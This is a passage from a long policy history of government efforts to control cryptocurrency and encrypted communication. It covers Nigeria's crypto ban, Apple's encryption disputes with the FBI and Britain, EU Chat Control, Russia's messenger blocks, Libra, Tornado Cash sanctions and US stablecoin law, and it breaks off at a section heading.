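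After Nigeria's central bank cut off the exchanges, customers moved to peer-to-peer trading. A seller places coins with an online platform, which locks them. The buyer sends naira to the seller's personal bank account, the seller confirms that the money arrived, and the platform releases the coins. The bank sees one Nigerian paying another and cannot easily tell the payment from rent or a family gift. The exchanges could have told the central bank who was trading. Without them, it faced millions of payments that it could not distinguish from any others.

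Chainalysis estimated that Nigerians received $56.7 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023, 9 percent more than a year earlier, while the ban was fully in force. These figures are rough and count some coins more than once, but they leave little doubt that the trade survived. The eNaira, the digital currency that the central bank launched as an alternative in October 2021, did much worse. An International Monetary Fund study found that 98.5 percent of its wallets went unused in a typical week.

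In December 2023, under a new governor, the central bank let banks serve licensed cryptocurrency businesses again. But when the naira fell sharply in early 2024, officials blamed Binance, blocked exchange websites and detained two of the company's executives. One escaped, and the other, an American, Tigran Gambaryan, spent eight months in custody. A March 2025 law treated digital assets as securities under a regulator's supervision, and since January 2026 exchanges have had to report customers' transactions to the tax authorities.

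The ban models help explain why Nigeria's ban failed and China's partly succeeded. Nigerians distrusted the naira, which made them value cryptocurrency more, and those who traded through personal accounts were unlikely to be punished. China had a more stable currency, was much better able to enforce its orders, and could detect mining from electricity use.

### How many countries ban it, and whether traders leave

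Nigeria's order was an implicit ban, the Law Library of Congress's (2021) term for a rule that bars banks from dealing in cryptocurrency or serving people who do, or that bans exchanges. An absolute ban makes cryptocurrency itself illegal. Business Insider reported the library's counts.

| | Absolute bans | Implicit bans |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 15 |
| November 2021 | 9 | 42 |

Governments overwhelmingly preferred to act on banks and exchanges, but nine countries had absolute bans in 2021: Algeria, Bangladesh, China, Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Nepal, Qatar and Tunisia. Nobody has published a fully comparable count since. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that tracks 75 countries, listed ten with general bans in 2025, 20 with partial bans and 45 where cryptocurrency was legal. Some bans have also hidden a state's own interest in cryptocurrency. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on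 mining in May 2026, but an analyst quoted by Philpot says the state itself does most of the country's mining.

Governments that chose to regulate were often warned that traders would leave for more lenient countries. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, Feinstein and Werbach (2021) looked for changes in trading after governments introduced licensing regimes, prosecuted fraud or enforced money-laundering rules, and found almost none. Their result concerns Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded coins, and they note that American exchanges sometimes avoided listing other coins.

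*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, by Auer and Claessens, found that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers responded to regulatory news, and that news of general bans was among the most damaging. Such news can depress a market everywhere without moving customers from one country to another. India's taxes had a clearer effect on where people traded. The Esya Centre, a think tank in Delhi, estimated that Indians moved more than $3.8 billion of trading to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022. A 1 percent charge on every sale can wipe out a frequent trader's profit, while having to give a name is little burden to an honest trader.

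## Orders to companies and blocked apps, 2016 to 2026: the second dispute over encryption

Apple designed its 2014 iPhone software so that the company could not unlock a customer's phone. Within two years, the American government tried to make Apple write software to help unlock one. In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with the police. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, and the county that employed him agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode.

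### Apple against the FBI

An iPhone combines the passcode with a key built into its processor, so the FBI had to make its guesses on the phone itself. After several wrong guesses the phone imposed longer and longer delays, and after ten it might erase the key to its data. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would do three things:

- leave the data alone however many guesses failed
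- accept guesses by cable from a computer
- add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that help them carry out their work. Only Apple could comply easily, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has digitally signed. Each passcode guess took about 0.08 seconds, so the FBI could have tried every four-digit passcode in 13 minutes and every six-digit one in 22 hours, but a passcode of six lower-case letters and digits could have taken five and a half years.

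Apple refused, although it could have limited the software to this one phone and kept it on its own premises. It argued that other prosecutors and other governments would soon demand the same. The Manhattan district attorney already had 175 locked Apple devices waiting to be unlocked. Apple also argued that code is speech, citing *Junger*, and that the government could not compel it to write any. In a Brooklyn drug case that month, another magistrate judge held that the 1789 act gave the government no such power.

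No higher court settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because someone had sold the FBI a way into the phone. In 2021 the *Washington Post* identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. Senator Dianne Feinstein had put the price at $900,000. According to a 2018 report by the department's inspector general, the FBI's codebreaking unit had not asked all the bureau's outside suppliers for help before the government went to court. A senior FBI official told the inspector general she had worried that the unit's chief would rather beat Apple in court than find a technical solution.

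Congress never passed a law to fill the gap, and police forces bought phone-cracking tools instead. The research group Upturn reported that more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had them by 2020. These tools work on phones the police already hold, so they help police investigate suspects but are of little use for watching a whole population.

### Britain's secret notices

Britain had the statute that American prosecutors lacked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) describes as an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it. Agencies still need a separate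 warrant to obtain anyone's data.

In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' backups and photos and can decrypt them for the police. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold the keys. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026), and said existing users would have to turn it off. iMessages stayed end-to-end encrypted in Britain. But a standard iCloud backup contains a copy of the key to the owner's stored messages, so the police could still read many of them with Apple's help.

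The American government objected because the order reportedly covered customers everywhere. President Trump compared it to what one hears about China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. On 19 August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September, this time for British users' data, and that the American government was no longer pressing Britain to back down.

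Apple had begun a legal challenge in early 2025, and Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own soon afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson complained to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress.

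On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny it. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that case in the first half of 2027. The contents of the notice remain secret. In late November, customers outside Britain could still use Advanced Data Protection.

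In a defence quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that elected governments should make such decisions rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". But a warrant to search a house does not require every builder to fit locks that the builder can open. Apple avoided building a new means of access by withdrawing the feature, so the attempt at co-option instead suppressed a product in one country.

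### Australia's three kinds of request

Australia passed a similar law in December 2018, on parliament's last sitting day of the year. Officials can ask a company to help voluntarily, order it to help in ways it already can, or order it to build a new capability. A company that disobeys an order can be fined about A$10 million.

The law also bars officials from demanding a "systemic weakness", which it defines to include a new ability to decrypt messages. Critics said the definition was vague and that a tool built for one target could be used on others. Officials cannot use the law against end-to-end encryption if they read the ban broadly, but a narrow reading could let them demand what Britain demanded of Apple.

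Police made little use of the law at first, with seven requests in its first seven months and 11 in the following year, all voluntary. In 2024 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, was still publicly asking technology companies to cooperate and warning that he might compel them. The law may still have influenced companies, since a company may agree to a voluntary request because it knows an order could follow.

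### Checking the message before it is encrypted

Britain and Australia wanted companies to be able to decrypt messages on demand. Another proposal, called client-side scanning, was to inspect messages on the sender's phone before they were encrypted. Apple announced the most carefully designed version in August 2021, to find images of child sexual abuse among photos customers uploaded to iCloud.

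1. Child-protection organisations compute a fingerprint of each abuse image they know about. The fingerprint is a short number designed to stay the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture.
2. Apple puts a scrambled list of these fingerprints on every phone.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone compares its fingerprint with the list and attaches the result in encrypted form. Neither the phone nor its owner learns the result.
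4. Apple's servers can read the results only after about 30 matches from one account. An employee then looks at the matching images and reports the customer if they show abuse.

The case for scanning is that encryption hides child-abuse material that companies could otherwise find and report. Companies that can see their customers' files have long checked them against such lists, and in 2023 the American clearing house for child-abuse reports received 36.2 million reports. That December, Meta began to encrypt Facebook Messenger end to end by default, and in 2024 the clearing house received 20.5 million reports. Some of the fall came from a change in how companies group reports, but the number of separate incidents still fell to 29.2 million, and the clearing house blamed encryption for much of the decline. Many reports lead nowhere, but some lead the police to a child they would not otherwise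 have found.

In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued that client-side scanning could be made safe in many situations. For example, several child-protection groups in different countries could each vouch for the list of images to scan for, so that no single government could add a political image.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a paper by fourteen security researchers, had already argued the opposite. The researchers included Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and Matt Blaze, who broke the Clipper chip's access field. They accepted that such a system leaves the encryption intact, but thought this didn't matter if the phone has read the message first. The phone's owner cannot check what the fingerprints stand for, and the same software could look for a protest leaflet if a government ordered its maker to change the list. An abuser can avoid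 detection by altering an image or using another app, and an attacker can make a harmless picture that matches. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders extracted its fingerprinting program from the iPhone's software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks, but it shelved the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said, much as its critics had, that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

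The two sides disagreed mostly about institutions. Levy and Robinson trusted independent groups to control the list, while the researchers expected a government to overrule those groups eventually. Apple had promised to refuse government demands, but it could not guarantee that courts in every country would allow it to refuse.

Fingerprints only find images that someone has already catalogued. To find new images, or adults grooming children, software has to guess, and errors matter much more. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, of which one in a million is grooming. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand would find 900 real cases and flag about a million innocent messages. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare will produce mostly false alarms unless the software is extraordinarily accurate.

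### The European Union's long negotiation

In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to detect grooming and both known and new images of child sexual abuse, even on encrypted services. Opponents called this "Chat Control". In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that orders should exempt encrypted messages and cover only suspects. The Council, which represents the member governments, could not agree on a position for another two years, partly because Germany would not support compulsory scanning of encrypted chats.

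The Council settled its position on 26 November 2025, dropping the obligation to scan messages. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) expected the new text to push companies into "voluntary" scanning by rewarding those that did it. The argument then moved to messages that companies can already read. The Council wanted to let companies scan all their users' messages, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan those of suspects, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026).

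A temporary law already allowed voluntary scanning of messages. In July 2026, Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats from that law's replacement, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The replacement runs until April 2028. Talks on a permanent law failed again on 29 September. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), who has campaigned against the proposal for years, attributed the failure to public pressure and Parliament's firmness. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law too. They still disagree about new images, grooming and whether a judge must approve detection, and planned to meet again on 8 December.

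Europe has therefore come close to accommodating encryption in this one law, but its officials are still trying to get access by other means. In June 2025 the Commission published plans for a "technology roadmap" on encryption and for better decryption tools at Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

### Police inside the criminals' own networks

European police had meanwhile read an enormous number of encrypted messages without any of these laws. Small companies sold modified phones, often for more than €1,000 plus a subscription, to customers who wanted to hide their messages from the police. In three operations, police used these phones to gather evidence.

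| Network | Users | Messages collected | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | More than 60,000 | 115 million conversations | 6,558 worldwide by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000 | About 1 billion | 48 in Belgium on the first day, in March 2021 |
| Anom | More than 12,000 devices | 27 million | More than 800 by June 2021 |

French police found EncroChat's servers in Roubaix and in April 2020 used them to send software to customers' phones. The software copied messages from the handsets, where they were readable, until the company noticed in June and told customers to throw their phones away. Belgian, Dutch and French investigators copied Sky ECC's traffic from its servers for well over a year before they could decrypt much of it.

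The FBI went further with Anom and ran the network itself. In 2018 it recruited a developer who was building a new brand of phone for criminals. Each phone secretly attached a key to every message, somewhat as the Clipper chip had attached its access field, and sent a copy to a server that investigators controlled. Australian police helped the developer's contacts sell the first phones, and drug traffickers then recommended them to one another. Unlike Anom's buyers, Clipper's had known that the government held a key, and hardly anyone bought it.

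Hacking and deception worked here because each network had a few servers, a small staff and, according to the police, mostly criminal customers. These methods would be much harder to use on WhatsApp, which has billions of users and a large security team, and they would be harder to defend in court. Even with EncroChat, the police collected everyone's messages first and looked for crimes afterwards, and defendants in several countries have argued that this was unlawful. Still, the operations weaken the claim that police can get no evidence without a general back door.

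### Russia blocks Telegram and fails

In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded the encryption keys to Telegram, a messaging app that Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolai had founded in 2013. A 2016 law required companies to supply such keys. Telegram's lawyers answered that the app's design made this impossible, and Pavel Durov sent the head of the FSB two metal keys. The lawyers' answer was true only of Telegram's optional "secret chats". Telegram holds the keys to ordinary chats, so it could have handed over much of what the FSB wanted but refused.

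On 16 April 2018 Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, ordered Russian networks to block Telegram. For *The Telegram ban* (2021), Ermoshina and Musiani interviewed 23 engineers, activists, journalists and internet providers to find out why the order failed. Telegram kept changing its network addresses, using servers rented from Google and Amazon. Roskomnadzor then blocked millions of those companies' addresses, which cut off unrelated shops and services but not Telegram. Smaller internet providers did not always obey the order, and government departments kept using their own Telegram channels. The app's Russian audience doubled to 30 million by 2020, and the government lifted the ban that June.

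### Russia tries again with its own messenger

Russia had better equipment for its second attempt. Since 2019 Russian law has required every internet provider to install state-controlled filters that can recognise and interfere with traffic, so Roskomnadzor no longer depends on providers to carry out its orders. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying they wanted to stop fraud and sabotage. It also reports that they began slowing down Telegram on 10 February 2026 and confirmed two days later that they had blocked WhatsApp.

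The Russian government also had a replacement in Max, a messenger launched in March 2025 by VK, a technology company whose owners are close to the government. Max has no end-to-end encryption, according to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026). The government required phone sellers to install it and moved school and university chats onto it. Some users said the government also locked them out of the state services website unless they had Max.

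| Monthly users in Russia, in millions | December 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 70 | 77.5 | 86.2 |
| Telegram | 93.6 | 95.7 | 75.7 |
| WhatsApp | 94.5 | 80.3 | 63.5 |

The December figures come from The Moscow Times (2026), the February ones from Human Rights Watch, and the June ones from the research company Mediascope, as reported by the Russian journalist Proskura (2026). Daily use changed more. In June, 69 million people opened Max on an average day, compared with 35.4 million for Telegram and 23.6 million for WhatsApp. By October, Max had passed 90 million a day, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026), even though Apple and Google had removed it from their app stores in the summer.

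Another firm, Digital Budget, disagrees about Telegram. According to its figures, reported by CNews (2026), Telegram grew from 91 million to 114 million users on Android phones in the year to September 2026, while WhatsApp fell from 82 million to 57.9 million. Some people now carry a second phone, which may inflate the count but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both firms agree that WhatsApp lost around 30 percent of its users and kept well over 50 million.

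Many of those who stayed use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's online activity by sending it through a server abroad. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026) reports that in early April Telegram worked only 5 percent of the time without a VPN, and at least 40 percent of Russians used one. The state had blocked 469 VPN services by February, and in April it told big websites to turn away people using the rest. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) describes a designer who turns on a VPN to message friends on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and keeps Max on a separate phone because she does not trust the app.

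The block has also hurt the government. Domańska reports that front-line troops lost a useful tool, that 85 percent of companies in one survey called the effects of the internet restrictions critical or significant, and that pro-government channels on Telegram lost more of their views than opposition ones. President Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April, though prices, taxes and the war probably contributed. He accepted this damage, whereas in 2020 his government gave up its earlier block.

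Domańska judged in April that Max had failed to become popular, but the June figures made that judgment out of date within weeks. Russia has still not stopped determined people from using foreign apps, but it has made those apps inconvenient enough that tens of millions of people now do much of their daily messaging on a service the state can read. China reached a similar position earlier, because most of its people already used the domestic app WeChat when it blocked WhatsApp in 2017.

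### Salt Typhoon and the advice to encrypt

In the United States, a foreign intrusion helped the cause of encryption more than any court case did. In autumn 2024 investigators found that a group known as Salt Typhoon, which American officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The intruders took records of many customers' calls, listened to some calls and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Reporters found that the intruders had reached systems the companies maintained to carry out these wiretaps, as CALEA had required since 1994.

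On 3 December 2024 Jeff Greene, an official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, told reporters on a press call that "encryption is your friend" and advised Americans to use it for texts and calls. An FBI official on the same call also recommended encryption, but said it should be "responsibly managed", the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it to. The encryption in WhatsApp and Signal does not allow this. Two weeks later Greene's agency told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

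The government had not given up wiretaps, and CALEA stayed in force. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, ruled that the act also required them to secure their networks against intruders. The commission, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling that November.

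## Libra, mixers and stablecoins, 2019 to 2026: from resistance to sponsorship

In June 2019 Facebook, which owned WhatsApp and had about 2.4 billion monthly users, announced plans for a currency called Libra. Central banks worried that almost everyone might use it, whereas their concern with Bitcoin had mostly been who its users were.

### How governments stopped Libra without a law

Libra was to be a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed price. That price is usually one dollar, but Facebook chose to tie Libra to a basket of currencies: 50 percent dollars, 18 percent euros, 14 percent yen, 11 percent pounds and 7 percent Singapore dollars. An association in Geneva would issue the coins and back them with bank deposits and short-term government debt. Its 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal.

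The basket made Libra a unit of money that no government issued. If the euro had fallen by 10 percent against the dollar, a Libra would have lost 1.8 percent of its dollar value, whatever any central bank wanted. The association could also have changed the basket's weights. If each Facebook user had held $100 in Libra, the reserve would have reached $240 billion.

In July 2019 Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that Libra raised serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In September the French and German finance ministers declared that "no private entity can claim monetary power". The following month a G7 working group said that no such project should start until it had dealt with the risks.

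None of these statements had the force of law, and Congress never passed a bill against Libra. Libra's opponents put pressure on Facebook's partners instead. On 8 October two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe, warning that joining Libra would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. PayPal had already left, and Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and Mercado Pago followed three days later. These companies depended on the goodwill of regulators in dozens of countries, and Libra was a small part of their plans.

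In April 2020 the association proposed coins tied to single currencies, and that December it changed its name to Diem. By 2021 it wanted only to launch a dollar coin through Silvergate, a California bank. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, said in 2024 that the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, had told Powell that allowing the launch would be political suicide. He said the Federal Reserve then called the participating banks to tell them it was not comfortable with a launch. Marcus admitted that he had not been in the room with Yellen and Powell. But Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, also said that federal regulators had made clear the project could not proceed. In January 2022 Diem sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million.

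Officials suppressed Libra, although nobody went to court. By the end, Facebook had given up the currency basket, the plan to be regulated in Switzerland and the name Libra, so the threat of a rival unit of money cannot explain the final refusal. Officials also did not want a company of Facebook's size and reputation to run a payment system.

### A mixer that nobody runs

Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, had no partners that a senator could write to. Ethereum is a blockchain that can store and run programs, called smart contracts, as well as record payments. Suppose Charlie wants to give a friend one ether, Ethereum's currency, without letting everyone who knows his address see where it came from.

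1. His computer picks two long random numbers and calculates a fingerprint of the pair. He sends the contract one ether and the fingerprint, which the contract adds to a public list.
2. He waits while other people deposit one ether each.
3. His computer produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces anyone who checks it that Charlie knows the numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list, but does not reveal which. He also publishes a fingerprint of the second number alone.
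4. The contract checks the proof and makes sure it has not seen the second fingerprint before. Then it pays one ether to a new address that Charlie has chosen. If he tried to withdraw again, the second fingerprint would be the same and the contract would refuse.

With 1,000 deposits in the pool, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from. Chaum's digital coins had offered similar privacy, but a bank had to check that nobody spent a coin twice. Tornado Cash uses a program for this check. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the program, so nobody could stop it without changing Ethereum itself.

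On 8 August 2022 the American Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, so Americans who used it for any purpose risked prosecution. The Treasury said that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But the $7 billion was the total that had passed through the mixer. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, could link about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

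GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed Tornado Cash's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. The Treasury clarified in September that it forbade only using the program, and that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code. This avoided the question in *Bernstein* of whether the government may restrict publication of a program.

### What the sanctions changed

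The contracts kept running, but far fewer people used them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared Ethereum's records from before and after the announcement, covering January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
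| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 |

Tornado Cash's main websites had gone offline, so ordinary users no longer had an easy way to reach the contracts. Some exchanges also began blocking coins that had passed through the mixer. Much of the sanctions' effect therefore came through intermediaries, even though the program itself had none. The study could not identify where users lived, so it does not show how many Americans obeyed.

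Users who stayed left their money in for longer. Three of the four ether pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, and the study cites this as evidence that the mixer still worked. But the fourth pool, for deposits of 100 ether, held most of the money, and its average fell by about 4,300 ether, more than the other three gained together (about 2,400). The mixer's earliest months, when the pools were small, also lower the averages from before the sanctions. Tornado Cash remained usable for hiding modest sums but became less useful to thieves moving millions.

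A payment also needs somebody to put it in a block. Since September 2022, Ethereum's computers have taken turns proposing the next block, and most buy a ready-made one from a specialist called a builder. Brownworth and colleagues looked at who was willing to include Tornado Cash payments:

- **Builders.** Several large ones included them until a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped. A single firm, Titan Builder, then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash payments that the twelve largest builders included.
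- **Proposers.** The two largest, which proposed 40 percent of blocks, accepted these payments throughout. Some others never did.
- **Other computers on the network.** About 7,500 keep copies of the ledger, and none appears to have rejected a block because it contained a Tornado Cash payment.

Blocks with Tornado Cash payments earned up to 23 percent less in fees, so profit does not explain why firms included them. The study attributes their choice to principle. It also shows how much a supposedly decentralised network can depend on one company. However, a delayed payment usually still went through, because only one builder had to be willing to include it.

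### The court frees the program, and juries try the programmers

Six users of Tornado Cash, with money from the exchange Coinbase, had sued the Treasury. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. The 1977 sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. They acknowledged that criminals benefited from this gap in the law but said it was up to Congress to close it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month the trial court barred the Treasury from putting the contracts back on the list.

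The ruling did not protect the developers. Dutch police had arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judges rejected his argument that he had merely written a neutral tool, finding that he and his colleagues had designed it without any barrier to criminals. He appealed, and the court let him await the outcome at home with an electronic tag.

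American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. Semenov has not faced trial. Storm's lawyers argued that he had never held anyone's money and could not have stopped the contracts. Prosecutors replied that he had helped run the website, recruited people to relay withdrawals, and profited from a token linked to the service. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the other two charges.

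Prosecutors have had an easier time with mixers that have an operator. Roman Sterlingov was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison for running Bitcoin Fog, which took custody of customers' coins. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict and accepted the tracing evidence that tied him to the service.

Meanwhile the Treasury abandoned two proposed rules that would have helped it watch this part of the market. One would have made banks and exchanges record and report certain payments to wallets whose owners hold their own keys. The other would have imposed special requirements on payments involving mixers. FinCEN (2026) withdrew both on 5 October, citing the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda". Both rules would have applied to financial institutions, which the Treasury can easily reach, so lack of a control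 point was not the reason for the withdrawal.

### Why Washington came to sponsor dollar tokens

By then the government had found a use for the kind of token it had refused to let Facebook issue. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote dollar stablecoins worldwide and forbade agencies to develop a digital currency of the central bank's own. In July he signed the GENIUS Act, which created a federal licensing system for stablecoins. It requires an issuer to:

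- hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills with no more than 93 days to run, or similar assets
- identify its customers and report suspicious payments, as a bank does
- be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when it receives a lawful order

The act, which takes full effect by 18 January 2027, also forbids issuers to pay interest. A large public company that is not mainly a financial business, such as Facebook's owner, needs the unanimous approval of three senior financial officials to issue a stablecoin. Congress thus gave officials a formal veto over projects like Libra, which an informal veto had ended.

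The freezing power is stronger than anything the government has over cash or Bitcoin. A stablecoin's program can hold a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer can add an address even if its owner has never dealt with the company. Tether, the largest issuer, had frozen more than $2 billion at the request of police forces by 2025. But the identity checks mainly cover people who buy from or sell to the issuer. Others can pass tokens among themselves without giving a name, and a quick thief can swap stolen stablecoins for ether before the issuer blocks them. Chainalysis estimated that stablecoins made up 63 percent of the value of illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2024.

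The Treasury had another reason to support stablecoins, because their reserves create demand for government debt. If people buy $1 billion of new tokens, the issuer might put $100 million in banks and spend $900 million on Treasury bills. The net effect on that demand depends on where the buyers kept their money before.

| Where the $1 billion was before | US debt it already helped to finance | Net change in demand for US debt |
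|---|---|---|
| Savings in a weak foreign currency | None | Up $900 million |
| A money market fund with 60% of its assets in Treasury bills | $600 million | Up $300 million |
| $100 notes | Up to $1 billion | Down by as much as $100 million |

The first row assumes that whoever sold the buyers their dollars did not have to sell Treasury bills to get them. In the last row, people hand in banknotes that the Federal Reserve had backed largely with government debt, so in time the Fed needs to hold less of that debt.

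At a yield of 4 percent, the issuer would earn $36 million a year on its Treasury bills, none of which it would have to share with token holders. If those holders had swapped dollar banknotes for their tokens, the Federal Reserve would lose about $40 million a year, most of which it normally passes to the Treasury as seigniorage. Washington therefore gains most when foreigners swap their own currencies for dollar tokens, and may lose when they swap dollar banknotes.

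Stablecoins were still worth only about $300 billion in October 2025, less than 1 percent of the federal debt, though Tether said it held more of that debt than South Korea did. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that $3.5 billion flowing into stablecoins lowered the yield on three-month Treasury bills by roughly 0.02 percentage points, and that an outflow of the same size raised it by two or three times as much. A panic among token holders could therefore raise the government's borrowing costs.

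The government also decided to keep bitcoins that courts had confiscated. In March 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury to put them in a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and not sell them. A White House adviser put the government's holdings at about 200,000 bitcoins, some of them from Silk Road. The order allows officials to acquire more only if it costs taxpayers nothing. The reserve gives the government a financial interest in Bitcoin's price, though it doesn't give it power over Bitcoin's users.

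### What the industry's money bought

Cryptocurrency companies had meanwhile become some of the largest political donors in the country. They spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article hostile to the industry. Much of it went to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had helped to scare off Libra's partners and by then chaired the Senate's banking committee. Other senators noticed when he lost his seat.

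The industry's main goal was the CLARITY Act, which would settle who regulates the rest of the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a smaller agency, both claim parts of it. A coin could move from the SEC's oversight to the CFTC's once its blockchain qualified as "mature", according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary by the bill-tracking service Amendment. The bill would also exempt some decentralised services from regulation.

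The House passed a version of the bill in July 2025, but on 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. One of the four did so only for procedural reasons, according to Davis-Diver, and the others feared that the bill would reduce lending by small local banks. Democrats wanted tighter limits on the president's profits. Trump earned more than $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency ventures in 2025, according to a Politico report quoted in Easley's *Trump Handed Huge Loss As Senate Democrats Block Bill* (2026).

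In the November elections the donors did badly in the races that mattered most. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that Brown won a Senate seat again, although cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $60 million against him. It puts the industry's total spending at about $200 million. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives a lower figure from a public tracker and says the groups had raised roughly $260 million.

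Lang and Price note that the industry won most of the races it entered. But the newsletter writer Molly White, who also counted spending by AI companies, reports that most were safe seats (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026). The two industries were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

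In mid-November Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing that the CLARITY Act now closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If the Senate does not act by 3 January 2027, the current text lapses. One industry executive does not expect progress for more than a year after that date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

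### Europe and the countries that fear the dollar

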